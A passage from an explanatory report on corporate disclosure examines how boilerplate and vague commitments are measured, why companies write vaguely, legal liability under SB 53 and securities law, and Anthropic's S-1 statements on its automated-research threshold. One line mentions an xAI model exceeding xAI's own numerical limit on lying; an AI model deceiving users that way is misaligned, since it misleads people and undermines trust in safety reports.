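The figures also depend on which emissions are counted as the company's own. Companies usually separate direct emissions from those caused by the electricity they buy and from those of their suppliers and customers. If a manufacturer sells its dirtiest factory and buys the same parts from the new owner, its direct emissions fall, though the factory emits as much as before. A reader therefore also needs the supplier figure, which is usually the least certain one on the form.

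### The European Union's retreat

The European Union went further than CDP by making detailed sustainability reports compulsory. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, was eventually meant to cover about 50,000 companies, with common standards and outside assurance. In 2025 the EU postponed reporting for most companies that hadn't yet started. A further law, completed in early 2026, limits the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million. The EU also dropped its plan to require stricter assurance later, and its advisers on reporting standards proposed removing more than half of the compulsory data points.

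Supporters of the cuts objected mainly to the cost of reporting. Companies had to collect hundreds of facts, often from suppliers that had never measured them, and pay for assurance. Supporters argued that this put European companies at a disadvantage. Critics replied that investors and banks would lose comparable information, and that companies which had already built reporting systems had spent the money for nothing.

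We can't tell from the number of exempted companies how much information the EU has given up. The Toxics Release Inventory also leaves out small users of chemicals, yet King and Lenox report that it covers more than 95% of the chemical industry's production by volume. Its thresholds depend largely on how many pounds of a chemical a plant handles. The European thresholds depend on staff and turnover, which are easier to check but less closely related to pollution. A quarry or a cement works can do a lot of damage with few employees. A reporting rule for AI that counted staff would have the same weakness, because a small team can develop a dangerous model.

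Even the companies that remain covered have some control over what they report. They first assess which environmental and social subjects are "material", or important enough to report, and can leave out many of the fields on the others. This spares a software company from reporting on fisheries, but a reader who finds no figure for water pollution has to examine the company's reasons before concluding that there was nothing to report.

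### Applying the same conditions to AI

The environmental figures were most useful when the form specified what the company had to count, in what unit and over what period, and when someone else had a related measurement. AI companies could meet some of these conditions fairly easily.

The wording of a form can mostly settle which models a disclosure covers. The form could list every version of a model available to customers and the most capable model that staff use internally, and require an entry for each. The company could still write "not tested", but readers would learn more from that than from a missing row.

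Units are harder to standardize because companies can mean different things by a "serious incident", whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere. King and Lenox needed a toxicity scale before they could add chemicals together, and people can dispute even a common scale. If a plant releases 4,000 fewer pounds of isopropyl alcohol and ten more pounds of arsenic, its total emissions fall by weight, but its pollution becomes much worse on their scale. Similarly, an AI company that reported 40 fewer incidents could have had 41 fewer rude answers and one more successful cyberattack. Until there is an accepted scale, publishing separate counts for each type of harm would be safer.

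AI test results are also hard to compare over several years. Utilities burned the same fuels in 2003 as in 1995, but AI companies keep replacing their tests because models soon get nearly everything right. This lets a company switch tests whenever its trend looks bad. A form could require the company to run both the old and new tests on at least one model before dropping the old one, so that readers could see how much of a change in the score came from switching tests.

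Outsiders can already test how public models behave, but they need other records to check what happens inside a company. Electricity records may be the closest AI equivalent of a utility's fuel report. If a company reported how much computing power it had used for training, an investigator could compare that figure with the number of chips it had and its data centres' electricity use. The comparison would be rough, because the company also uses those chips to answer users' questions, but a company that had left out a large training run would have to account for the extra electricity.

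## How can boilerplate be measured?

Most of what AI companies disclose about safety is prose, which outsiders can't check against air monitor readings or fuel reports. Researchers who study company accounts have found ways to measure how much of the text in thousands of reports is boilerplate, wording so general that many companies could use it unchanged.

A person can often spot boilerplate by asking whether another company could have written the same sentence. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes an SEC official applying this test to the annual report of Eagle Materials, a building-materials supplier. The company had warned that economic and market conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. The official called this "too broad and generic" and asked why the risk would be unique to that business. Checking every sentence this way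 is impractical across 80,000 reports, so researchers count text features that tend to accompany vagueness.

### Phrases that many companies share

One method looks for four-word phrases, because two writers rarely choose the same four words in a row by chance. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, apply it in four steps:

1. Split every report into sentences and list each run of four words within a sentence.
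2. For each country, pick out the phrases that appear in at least 60% of reports.
3. Drop those that appear in more than 80%, which are mostly legal wording or ordinary expressions such as "as a result of".
4. Mark every sentence that contains one of the remaining phrases.

Boilerplate share = words in marked sentences ÷ all words in the report

A sentence that opens with a stock phrase counts entirely as boilerplate, even if it ends with a useful figure. The researchers' conclusions stayed the same when they exempted sentences with informative numbers.

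A study of 87,608 English-language annual reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States, covering 1998 to 2011, found that on average 7% of the words were in boilerplate sentences. The researchers combined boilerplate with a measure of long words and sentences into one score. Companies with higher scores later had fewer analysts following them, less money from investment funds and shares that were harder to trade. On average, a company's share price didn't move on 28% of trading days, and a one-point rise in the score was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in that figure.

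The combined score cannot show how much of this came from boilerplate alone. Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared each company with itself over time, which rules out many other explanations, but they hesitate to call the link causal.

### Names, dates and amounts

Hope and colleagues measured specificity, the opposite of boilerplate. Their software finds seven kinds of detail in a text: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates.

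Specificity = number of specific items ÷ number of words

One example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", has two specific items (China and Microsoft) in nine words, so it scores 22%. A version that mentions only a "geographic segment" and a "supplier" scores zero.

The researchers applied the measure to the risk-factor sections of 14,865 American annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011. In this section, which the SEC made compulsory in 2005, companies describe what could go wrong. The sections averaged about five specific items per 100 words, excluding filler words. Accounting students rated a sample of the sections by hand, and their ratings correlated moderately with the software's (0.51).

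The researchers first tested whether share prices moved more in the three days around a filing when the report was more specific. They ignored the direction of the move, since a specific risk can be better or worse than investors had feared. Prices did move more, but only slightly. A typical increase in specificity (one standard deviation) added 0.08 percentage points to an average move of 4%. Dates and sums of money were the most informative items, while names of people, places and organisations had no significant effect as a group.

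Hope and colleagues checked whether the scores reflected some lasting trait of the companies by comparing the 2006 scores with price moves from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory. They found no relationship.

The second test used forecasts from Morgan Stanley analysts, who publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation beside their main forecast. If the analysts understand a company's risks, a wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations should mean that the price is likely to end up far from the main forecast. In 627 cases from the fifths of the sample with the most and least specific risk sections, this held only for the companies with specific sections.

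This measure may be less informative for AI developers, which spend huge sums on research. The effects on prices and trading appeared only among companies that reported no spending on research and development. Companies that reported such spending also wrote less specifically, probably to protect their secrets.

### Scoring two passages by hand

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) contains two passages from American risk-factor sections, one about losing key staff and one about a security breach. They show how the first two methods work, although neither is about AI. The three stock phrases in this table are only plausible candidates, because a real list would come from comparing thousands of reports.

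| | Key staff | Security breach |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 155 | 116 |
| Specific items | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0% | 0% |
| Boilerplate, if the list has only "material adverse effect on" | 48 words (31%) | 0 words (0%) |
| Boilerplate, if "there can be no" is added | 82 words (53%) | 0 words (0%) |
| Boilerplate, if "could materially adversely affect" is added too | 82 words (53%) | 51 words (44%) |

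Neither passage contains a name, date or amount. The boilerplate score is much less stable than a count of these details. Both passages warn of the same kind of financial harm, but the one about the breach words it slightly differently, so its warning is not counted as boilerplate until that wording is added to the list. The first sentence of the breach passage refers to the danger only as "such events", so a company could use it unchanged under a heading about AI.

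Specificity can also mislead. Suppose a company wrote, "In March 2026 our board met Microsoft in Chicago to discuss our $4 million AI programme." That sentence has four specific items in 16 words, so it scores 25%, but it reveals nothing about risk. Another company might write, "Our chatbot gives wrong dosage advice so often that we have stopped offering it to hospitals." That sentence also has 16 words and scores zero, though an investor or a patient would much rather know what it says.

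Scores from different studies aren't comparable either. Hope and colleagues found about 54 specific items per 1,000 words in risk-factor sections. Dyer and colleagues used the same software and found a median of 14, but they selected paragraphs about risk factors instead of taking whole sections, and they don't mention removing filler words. Their boilerplate figure is 29% for American reports and 7% for the other countries, but they counted any phrase shared by at least 75% of companies and describe no upper limit.

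The phrase method would work badly on AI safety frameworks for a simpler reason: only twelve of the Seoul signatories have published one. A phrase would need to appear in only eight frameworks to pass the 60% mark, and some phrases would pass because the companies were all answering the same pledge.

### Text that changes from one year to the next

A third method compares a company's report with its own previous one. A common way to do this is cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears:

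Similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the number of times word i appears in last year's report and bᵢ the number of times it appears in this year's. Two reports that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. For example, last year's report might contain only "risk" three times and "model" once, and this year's might add "breach" twice. The numerator is then 10, the denominator is about 11.8, and the similarity is 0.85.

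In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) used the complete history of quarterly and annual filings by American companies to see what happened after companies changed their wording. An investor who bought shares in companies that had kept their text and bet against those that had changed it would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond the normal reward for the risk. Changes in the text also predicted later profits, news and bankruptcies. Share prices didn't react when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared them with the old ones.

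Repetition is therefore not a bad sign in itself, because if nothing has changed at a company, an accurate report should look much like the last one. When a company rewrites a paragraph it has left unchanged for years, there may well be a reason.

The method is best for finding which documents to read closely. In a 10,000-word safety framework, replacing one "will" with "may" would leave the similarity at almost exactly 1, even if the change turned a promise to pause training into an option. Cosine similarity also ignores word order, so a company could swap the conditions attached to two promises without affecting the score. Zhu compared AI safety frameworks commitment by commitment, which was far slower but could reveal changes like these.

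### Commitments without particulars

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it. For *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Webersinke (2024) trained a language model to find climate commitments in annual reports and label each one specific or non-specific.

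Cheap talk = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

A promise to "reduce our footprint" is non-specific, while a promise to cut direct emissions by 30% by 2030 is specific. A company with eight non-specific promises and two specific ones would score 80%. The researchers scored 14,584 annual reports from large companies in rich countries, covering 2010 to 2020. Companies with a higher share of non-specific promises tended to have faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage.

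This is the easiest of the four measures to transfer to AI, because safety frameworks are full of commitments. Anthropic's promise to seek input from outside experts would count as cheap talk, while xAI's numerical limit on lying would not. The measure picks out promises that outsiders could check, but it doesn't cover whether a company keeps them. xAI, for example, soon released a model that exceeded its limit.

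This measure is also unreliable for companies that make few commitments. A company with one vague commitment scores 100%, the worst possible result, while a company with no commitments has no score. A company would also improve its score by deleting its vague commitments, even if the remaining specific ones were trivial.

### How American annual reports doubled in length

Dyer and colleagues used several of these measures to study how American annual reports changed between 1996 and 2013, in a sample of 75,991 reports from 10,452 companies. The median length rose from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The amount of boilerplate tripled, as did the amount of text repeated from the year before. Reports also had fewer specific items and informative numbers for their length.

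To find out what the companies had added, the researchers used software to group words that tend to appear together into 150 topics and estimate how many words in each report belonged to each topic. Three topics grew far more than the rest, and the growth in all three followed new rules.

| Topic | New rule | Words added to the median report | Text in boilerplate sentences | Informative numbers per 1,000 words |
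|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value of assets | Accounting standard, compulsory from late 2007 | 4,300 | 36% | 6.2 |
| Internal controls | Sarbanes-Oxley, from 2004 | 2,200 | 87% | 4.3 |
| Risk factors | SEC rule of 2005 | 2,100 | 29% | 1.3 |
| All text outside the compliance topics | None in particular | Not applicable | 23% | 18.9 |

The next fastest-growing topic added fewer than 600 words. Dyer and colleagues conclude that the three topics account for "virtually all" of the increase in length, but those topics added about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. The medians for individual topics don't have to add up to the median for the whole report, and text that matters in only one industry, such as a drug company's clinical trials, barely affects a median across all industries. The three rules clearly explain about a third of the growth, and the rest is less certain.

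The link between the rules and the added text is strong. Discussion of fair value was almost absent before 2007 and jumped when the standard took effect. Text on internal controls peaked at 3,900 words in 2006, then fell to about 2,100 after a new auditing standard let auditors combine two reports into one. The researchers ran the same software on 16,038 annual reports from outside the United States and found almost nothing on internal controls or risk factors at any point. Foreign companies faced many of the same economic changes but not the US rules on those two topics.

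Disclosures about internal controls have by far the highest share of boilerplate. Management's one-word answer, "effective" or "ineffective", now comes with about 2,000 words of mostly boilerplate text, including the auditor's.

The best evidence that requiring a topic can create boilerplate comes from companies with little to report. Companies with volatile share prices already wrote a good deal about their risks before a 2005 rule required it. The rule had its largest effect on companies with stable share prices. They had to write something, and general warnings were easiest to write, so they added a lot of text with more boilerplate and fewer numbers.

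Under the fair value standard, by contrast, companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, added more than twice as much text as companies with few, and neither group's text was consistently worse. Dyer and colleagues suggest that companies had more freedom to leave out what didn't matter to them. The standard's focus on actual valuations, which differ from company to company, may also have helped.

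International accounting standards are another exception. Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that companies that adopted them wrote longer reports with a lower share of boilerplate, by about 0.8 percentage points against an average of 7%. These standards require substantive detail on matters such as leases, pensions and share-based pay. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers appear to have drawn up one list of phrases per country for the whole period. Stock phrases that arrived with the standards in 2005 were therefore less likely to reach the 60% threshold.

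Voluntary reporting doesn't prevent boilerplate either. *Informing or Obfuscating Stakeholders* (2020) examined integrated reports, which combine financial results with sustainability and governance. When companies adopted the format voluntarily, their reports were longer and more complex and contained more boilerplate.

### AI risk factors and machine-written text

AI is becoming a standard topic in annual reports, although no disclosure rule is specific to it. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) cites an analysis in which 56% of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk factor in their latest reports. SEC staff who wrote to companies about these disclosures consistently asked for more specifics. The Council also collected 7,856 filings announcing AI-related events since November 2022. Most were about commercial matters such as licensing deals,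 and risks rarely featured, although the Council had not yet analysed the full text.

It proposes a permanent AI section in the annual report, covering strategy, governance, risk management and the suppliers a company depends on. The history of the risk-factor section suggests that the first three would attract boilerplate. A supermarket with one customer-service chatbot, for example, would have to describe its AI governance, and its lawyers would probably copy the wording from another supermarket's report. The question about suppliers is more promising, because it is hard to answer properly without naming them.

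Companies also have a reason to sound specific, whether or not the details are important. *Fruitless effort?* found in experiments that amateur investors judged a company more favourably when it gave specific details of how it managed a risk than when it disclosed nothing. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* found that specific wording made people more willing to invest when the text was about the causes of a risk, apparently because the risk seemed more knowable.

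Specific prose used to take some effort because someone had to look up the names and figures. A language model can now add them in seconds, and it can defeat the other measures just as easily. Changing "could have a material adverse effect on" to "could seriously damage" in the passage about key staff would cut the boilerplate share in the first version of the example from 31% to zero without adding any facts. A model could also give every vague commitment a date, or reword an entire report each year so that the one paragraph with a real change no longer stood out.

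All four measures were tested on reports from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they may no longer predict what they once did. Companies can now remove stock phrases easily, so a low boilerplate score means much less than it used to. A high score is probably still a bad sign, because it suggests that the company made little effort.

Readers, too, could use a language model to list every name, date and amount in a disclosure and search for an outside record of each. This is closer to the audits of claims in system cards than to counting words. It takes longer than counting words but is harder to defeat with better prose, because a company can quickly generate a convincing sentence about an outside test but not the tester's own published account of it.

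## Why do companies write vaguely, and when does a false statement cost them?

A company that broke its safety promises can publish prose as convincing as that of a company that kept them. The harder a disclosure is for the first company to make than for the second, the more readers learn from it. Companies with something to hide have a reason to be vague, but honest ones often write vaguely too, partly because American law makes vague statements safer than precise ones.

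### What a disclosure is worth to a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company kept a promise, which is the same as odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the reader sees a disclosure:

Odds after = odds before × (share of compliant companies that would make the disclosure ÷ share of non-compliant companies that would)

If every compliant company ticks "yes" and 90% of the others do too, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a company complies should then be only about 53% confident. If the form instead asks for evidence that 80% of compliant companies and 10% of the others can produce, the ratio is 8.

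| What the company does (invented figures) | Compliant companies | Other companies | Belief that it complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks "yes" | 100% | 90% | About 53% |
| Ticks "no" | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Produces the evidence | 80% | 10% | About 89% |
| Doesn't produce it | 20% | 90% | About 18% |

A "no" is conclusive but rare. If 100 companies fill in the yes/no form, half of them compliant, the reader learns a great deal about the five that answer "no" and almost nothing about the 95 that answer "yes". When asked for evidence, 45 of the same 100 companies produce it and 55 don't. Ten of those 55 kept their promise and may just have poor records, so the request can count against honest companies.

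Rice and Weber's study of American internal control reports found that 67.6% of companies that had weak controls and later restated their accounts had not reported a weakness. If every company with sound controls declares them effective, such a company is about 1.5 times as likely to do so as one with weak controls. The word "effective" would then raise a reader's belief that the controls are sound from 50% to about 60%.

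Detail that any company could generate with a language model is about as likely to appear when the company's claim is false as when it is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A test report published separately by a named outsider has a much higher ratio.

### Why silence doesn't expose the rest

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that good companies will disclose voluntarily and that readers will infer from silence that the others are worse. In a simple example, five companies would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 for safety, and each can prove its score or stay silent but can't fake a score. If all five stay silent, readers assume each scores the average, 50, so the companies with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The three silent companies now average 30, which gives the company with 50 a reason to publish. The last two average 20, so the company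 with 30 publishes as well, and readers can work out who scored 10.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this process stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing costs each company the equivalent of 25 points, for instance because competitors learn from it. The companies with 90 and 70 still publish. The company with 50 would be left with 25, less than the 30 that readers assume for a silent company. It therefore stays silent, and readers can no longer tell it from the bad company.

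Detailed disclosures can harm AI companies, often by revealing secrets such as how they guard their model weights or speed up their research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since competitors can read public disclosures too, but a company with worrying evidence could give the same reason for redacting it.

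Readers also have to know that a company has the information. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a silent company never ran a test or ran it and disliked the result.

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, companies can stay silent but can't lie. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model covers cheap talk, meaning claims that nobody can verify. In their best-known example, put on a 100-point scale, every score is equally likely. Suppose a company wants readers to think it is five points safer than it is. Readers can't trust an exact score, because a company with 60 would report 65, but they can trust a vaguer message, because a company has less to gain from moving up a whole category. At most three categories are credible, roughly 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100. The top category covers more than half the scale, so more than half of all companies would use the same reassuring words. If a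 company wants to seem at least 25 points safer than it is, readers can learn nothing from any message.

Unverifiable statements can therefore convey only somewhat vague information, even when a company isn't trying to deceive anyone. But an AI developer selling a model usually wants to look as safe as possible whatever the truth, which is close to the worst case in the model of unverifiable talk. If readers can verify a document, the company is closer to the situation Grossman and Milgrom describe, where readers at least count silence against it.

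### Why vague promises are safer in court

To win a securities fraud case in the United States, investors must show, among other things, that a false statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Judges often reject claims based on general statements about ethics or safety because they consider such statements puffery, or praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

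In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued Cigna, a health insurer, after the government found serious failings in its Medicare business and stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Cigna's code of ethics had stressed integrity, and its annual reports had mentioned compliance policies and procedures. A federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal because it considered the code a textbook example of puffery and the statements about compliance too tentative and generic to mislead investors.

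The doctrine is sensible because nearly every large company says it values integrity and eventually employs someone who lacks it. If that statement counted as a guarantee, shareholders could turn almost any misconduct into a fraud case.

The case against SolarWinds, a software company, shows how precise wording changes the outcome. In 2023, after hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, the SEC accused it of exaggerating its security. The following year a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts that described the company's commitment to security in general terms. The judge allowed the claim about a "security statement" on the company's website to continue. That statement described particular practices, such as strong passwords and limits on access to its systems, and the SEC alleged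 that employees knew the company wasn't following them. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it too. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false.

These cases could lead an AI company's lawyer to prefer vague statements. Suppose the security team proposes the sentence "No more than 20 employees can copy our model weights, and every copy needs two approvals." If an investigator later finds that 30 people can copy the weights, the sentence is false. The lawyer might suggest "We take the security of our model weights extremely seriously" instead, which is legally safe whether 20 people or 2,000 have access. The specific details in the first sentence could help a reader judge the company's security, but they also create the legal risk.

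Vague wording isn't a complete defence, because judges consider the context. A general reassurance becomes riskier when the company knows that something specific has gone wrong. But a company choosing its words in advance still has a clear incentive to make statements that nobody can disprove.

### Consumer law and California's penalties

Consumer-protection law gives companies another reason to be careful. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. States have similar laws, and California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can count violations by the number of people affected, and the maximum penalty for 400 violations would be $1 million. Companies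 that sell to the government face separate penalties for false claims. Puffery is a defence to many consumer claims too, so consumer-protection law also applies mainly to specific statements.

SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks and transparency reports, prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone wouldn't protect a company that had skipped an obvious test.

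The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The ban on false statements covers every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power, but the penalty section names only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer could therefore break the ban without facing this penalty.

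To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers reduced the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, among other changes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The law could lose all its force if Congress overrides state AI laws, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

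A million dollars is a small sum for these companies. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so the maximum penalty is less than eight minutes of its revenue. The attorney general could allege several violations, and a public finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the fine.

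The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the ban. A risk qualifies only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would usually fall under consumer law instead.

SB 53 partly repeats the incentive to write vaguely that puffery creates. A large developer writes its own framework and can also face the penalty for failing to comply with it. If it promises three weeks of outside testing and a test lasts only two, it risks a penalty, but a promise to test "where appropriate" would be much harder to enforce. The word "misleading" offers some protection, because a literally true statement can still mislead.

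### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. A registration statement describes a company's business and the risks of buying its shares. Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

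Much of the safety language is general. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which no investor could easily disprove. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is startling in a share offering, but any developer of advanced AI could use the same words. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. He describes filings of this kind as mostly repetitive boilerplate with a few parts that matter.

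Anthropic gave investors one of the more precise statements. It said it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*. Outsiders can't check the dates, but the company's own records could prove them false. Anthropic presented the delay as an example of how safety work could slow its progress and affect its revenue.

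Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in substantial part to automated research, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one year. If a normal year would make training nine times more effective, a year at double the pace would make it 81 times more effective.

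Anthropic can qualify under the second route if it observes the doubling or merely expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared how the company described its position in successive documents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Original filing | No current model designated as exceeding the threshold. The company might not notice an acceleration until afterwards |
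| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to notice an acceleration in time |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The threshold is met, because of "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress |

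The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important news. Two days after the second amendment, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors had first learned of the decision from the filing.

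The public risk report had also been less informative than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote privately that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but most readers would picture something lower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't, so this is weak evidence of deception and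 better evidence of how much a vague phrase can leave out.

An outsider can't easily tell what Anthropic now has to do. The policy describes ambitious security research and close monitoring of AI development, but its roadmap goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic more firmly promises to have an outsider review any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. The company has reported crossing it on the basis of future models, while saying that its newest released model hasn't. Anthropic could therefore announce that it had met the threshold without clearly triggering the promised review. It also promises to delay development if necessary when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions hold.

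### When a safety statement is also a statement to investors

Buyers of newly offered shares get stronger legal protection than readers of a system card. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, or an omission that makes it misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. Rijo counted 22 underwriters on Anthropic's filing, and each has a reason to question its wording.

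| Law | Who can sue over a false safety statement | Is intent necessary? | Main financial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud rules | Investors and the SEC | Yes, or recklessness | Investors' losses |
| Section 11 | Buyers of the offered shares | Not for the company | Investors' losses, up to the offering price |
| California's unfair competition law | Public prosecutors, and consumers who lost money | No | Penalties of up to $2,500 per violation |
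| SB 53 | The attorney general | No, but reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

A false statement that took $1 off the value of each of 100 million shares could cost $100 million under section 11, a hundred times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

Securities law also makes some kinds of vagueness risky. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue Google's parent company over risk warnings that allegedly presented a security problem as a possibility when the company had already found one. Anthropic's first amendment removed a similar weakness. The company had originally warned that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

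Companies have more freedom when they state opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis, such as the fact that it made no serious enquiry. Anthropic's conclusion that it has met the threshold rests on forecasts, and Zinner notes that the company hasn't named the future models or said how much acceleration it expects. Investors would need to show more than that the forecasts were wrong. The usual legal protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover a company's first public offering, although clear warnings can still help the company in court.

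These laws protect people who lose money on shares, whose interests differ from the public's. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan centres on AI that improves AI. An investor might therefore welcome news that research has sped up, while a safety researcher would see it as a warning. A company has some reason to emphasise the acceleration to investors and understate it to safety researchers. Doing both is harder in a single public document, which may be the greatest benefit of putting safety thresholds in a securities filing.

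However, the filing isn't independently verified, and its cover states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Section 11 also encourages companies to add warnings, because investors are far more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one. A filing can therefore contain 69,800 words of risk factors, in which a few changed sentences matter more than most of the rest.

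### Does liability improve disclosure or silence companies?

Supporters of liability can use the same odds calculation. If 90% of non-compliant companies tick "yes" when lying carries no penalty, a serious penalty might cut that to 30%. The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.11 to 3.33, and a "yes" on the same form would raise a reader's confidence that the company complies from 50% to about 77%.

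Critics reply that honest companies also fear lawsuits, since even a false accusation is expensive to fight. If the penalty scares 40% of the compliant companies into leaving the answer blank, the ratio falls to 2 and a company that answers "yes" has only about a 67% chance of being compliant. Companies may also keep answering but switch to puffery. Rice, Weber and Wu's later study of controls reports gives some support to the concern about lawsuits, because companies that had warned of weak controls were more likely to face a class action after a restatement than companies that hadn't.

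Profit forecasts are a useful comparison because companies publish them voluntarily and investors sue over misleading ones. In 2002 Stephen Baginski, John Hassell and Michael Kimbrough compared forecasts by companies in the United States and in Canada, where shareholder lawsuits were less common. Canadian companies published more forecasts, and theirs were more precise and extended further ahead. American companies were relatively more likely to publish forecasts when profits were falling, a tendency Canadian companies didn't show. The greater threat of lawsuits seems to have made American companies disclose bad news sooner but forecast less often and less precisely. The two countries differ in other ways, so the law may not explain all of this.

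For AI safety, getting bad news earlier may justify losing some detail. A developer that admits it is about to cross a dangerous threshold gives others time to react, even if it doesn't explain how it knows. But outsiders need detail to check whether a company kept a promise, and liability for false statements alone gives companies little reason to provide it.

Requiring companies to report specific facts would make it harder for them to be vague. If a company must report how many people can copy its model weights, "we take security extremely seriously" is not an answer. The company has to give a true number, leave a visible blank, or risk a penalty for a false number. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, like the one in SB 53, would protect a company that had counted carefully and missed someone, but would be much less help to one that had never counted.

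## Who can check evidence that is not published?

If an AI company published a list of the employees who can copy its model weights, readers could judge its security better, but thieves would also know whom to bribe. Publishing the questions in a biological weapons test or the details of a training method causes similar problems. The company can instead show the evidence to an outsider, who publishes a conclusion about it. Readers then have to trust the outsider, so they need to know what the outsider saw, who paid for the work and whether the company could change the published text.

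The US government has tried several versions of this as a customer, since it can ask suppliers for facts that the public never sees.

### What software suppliers signed

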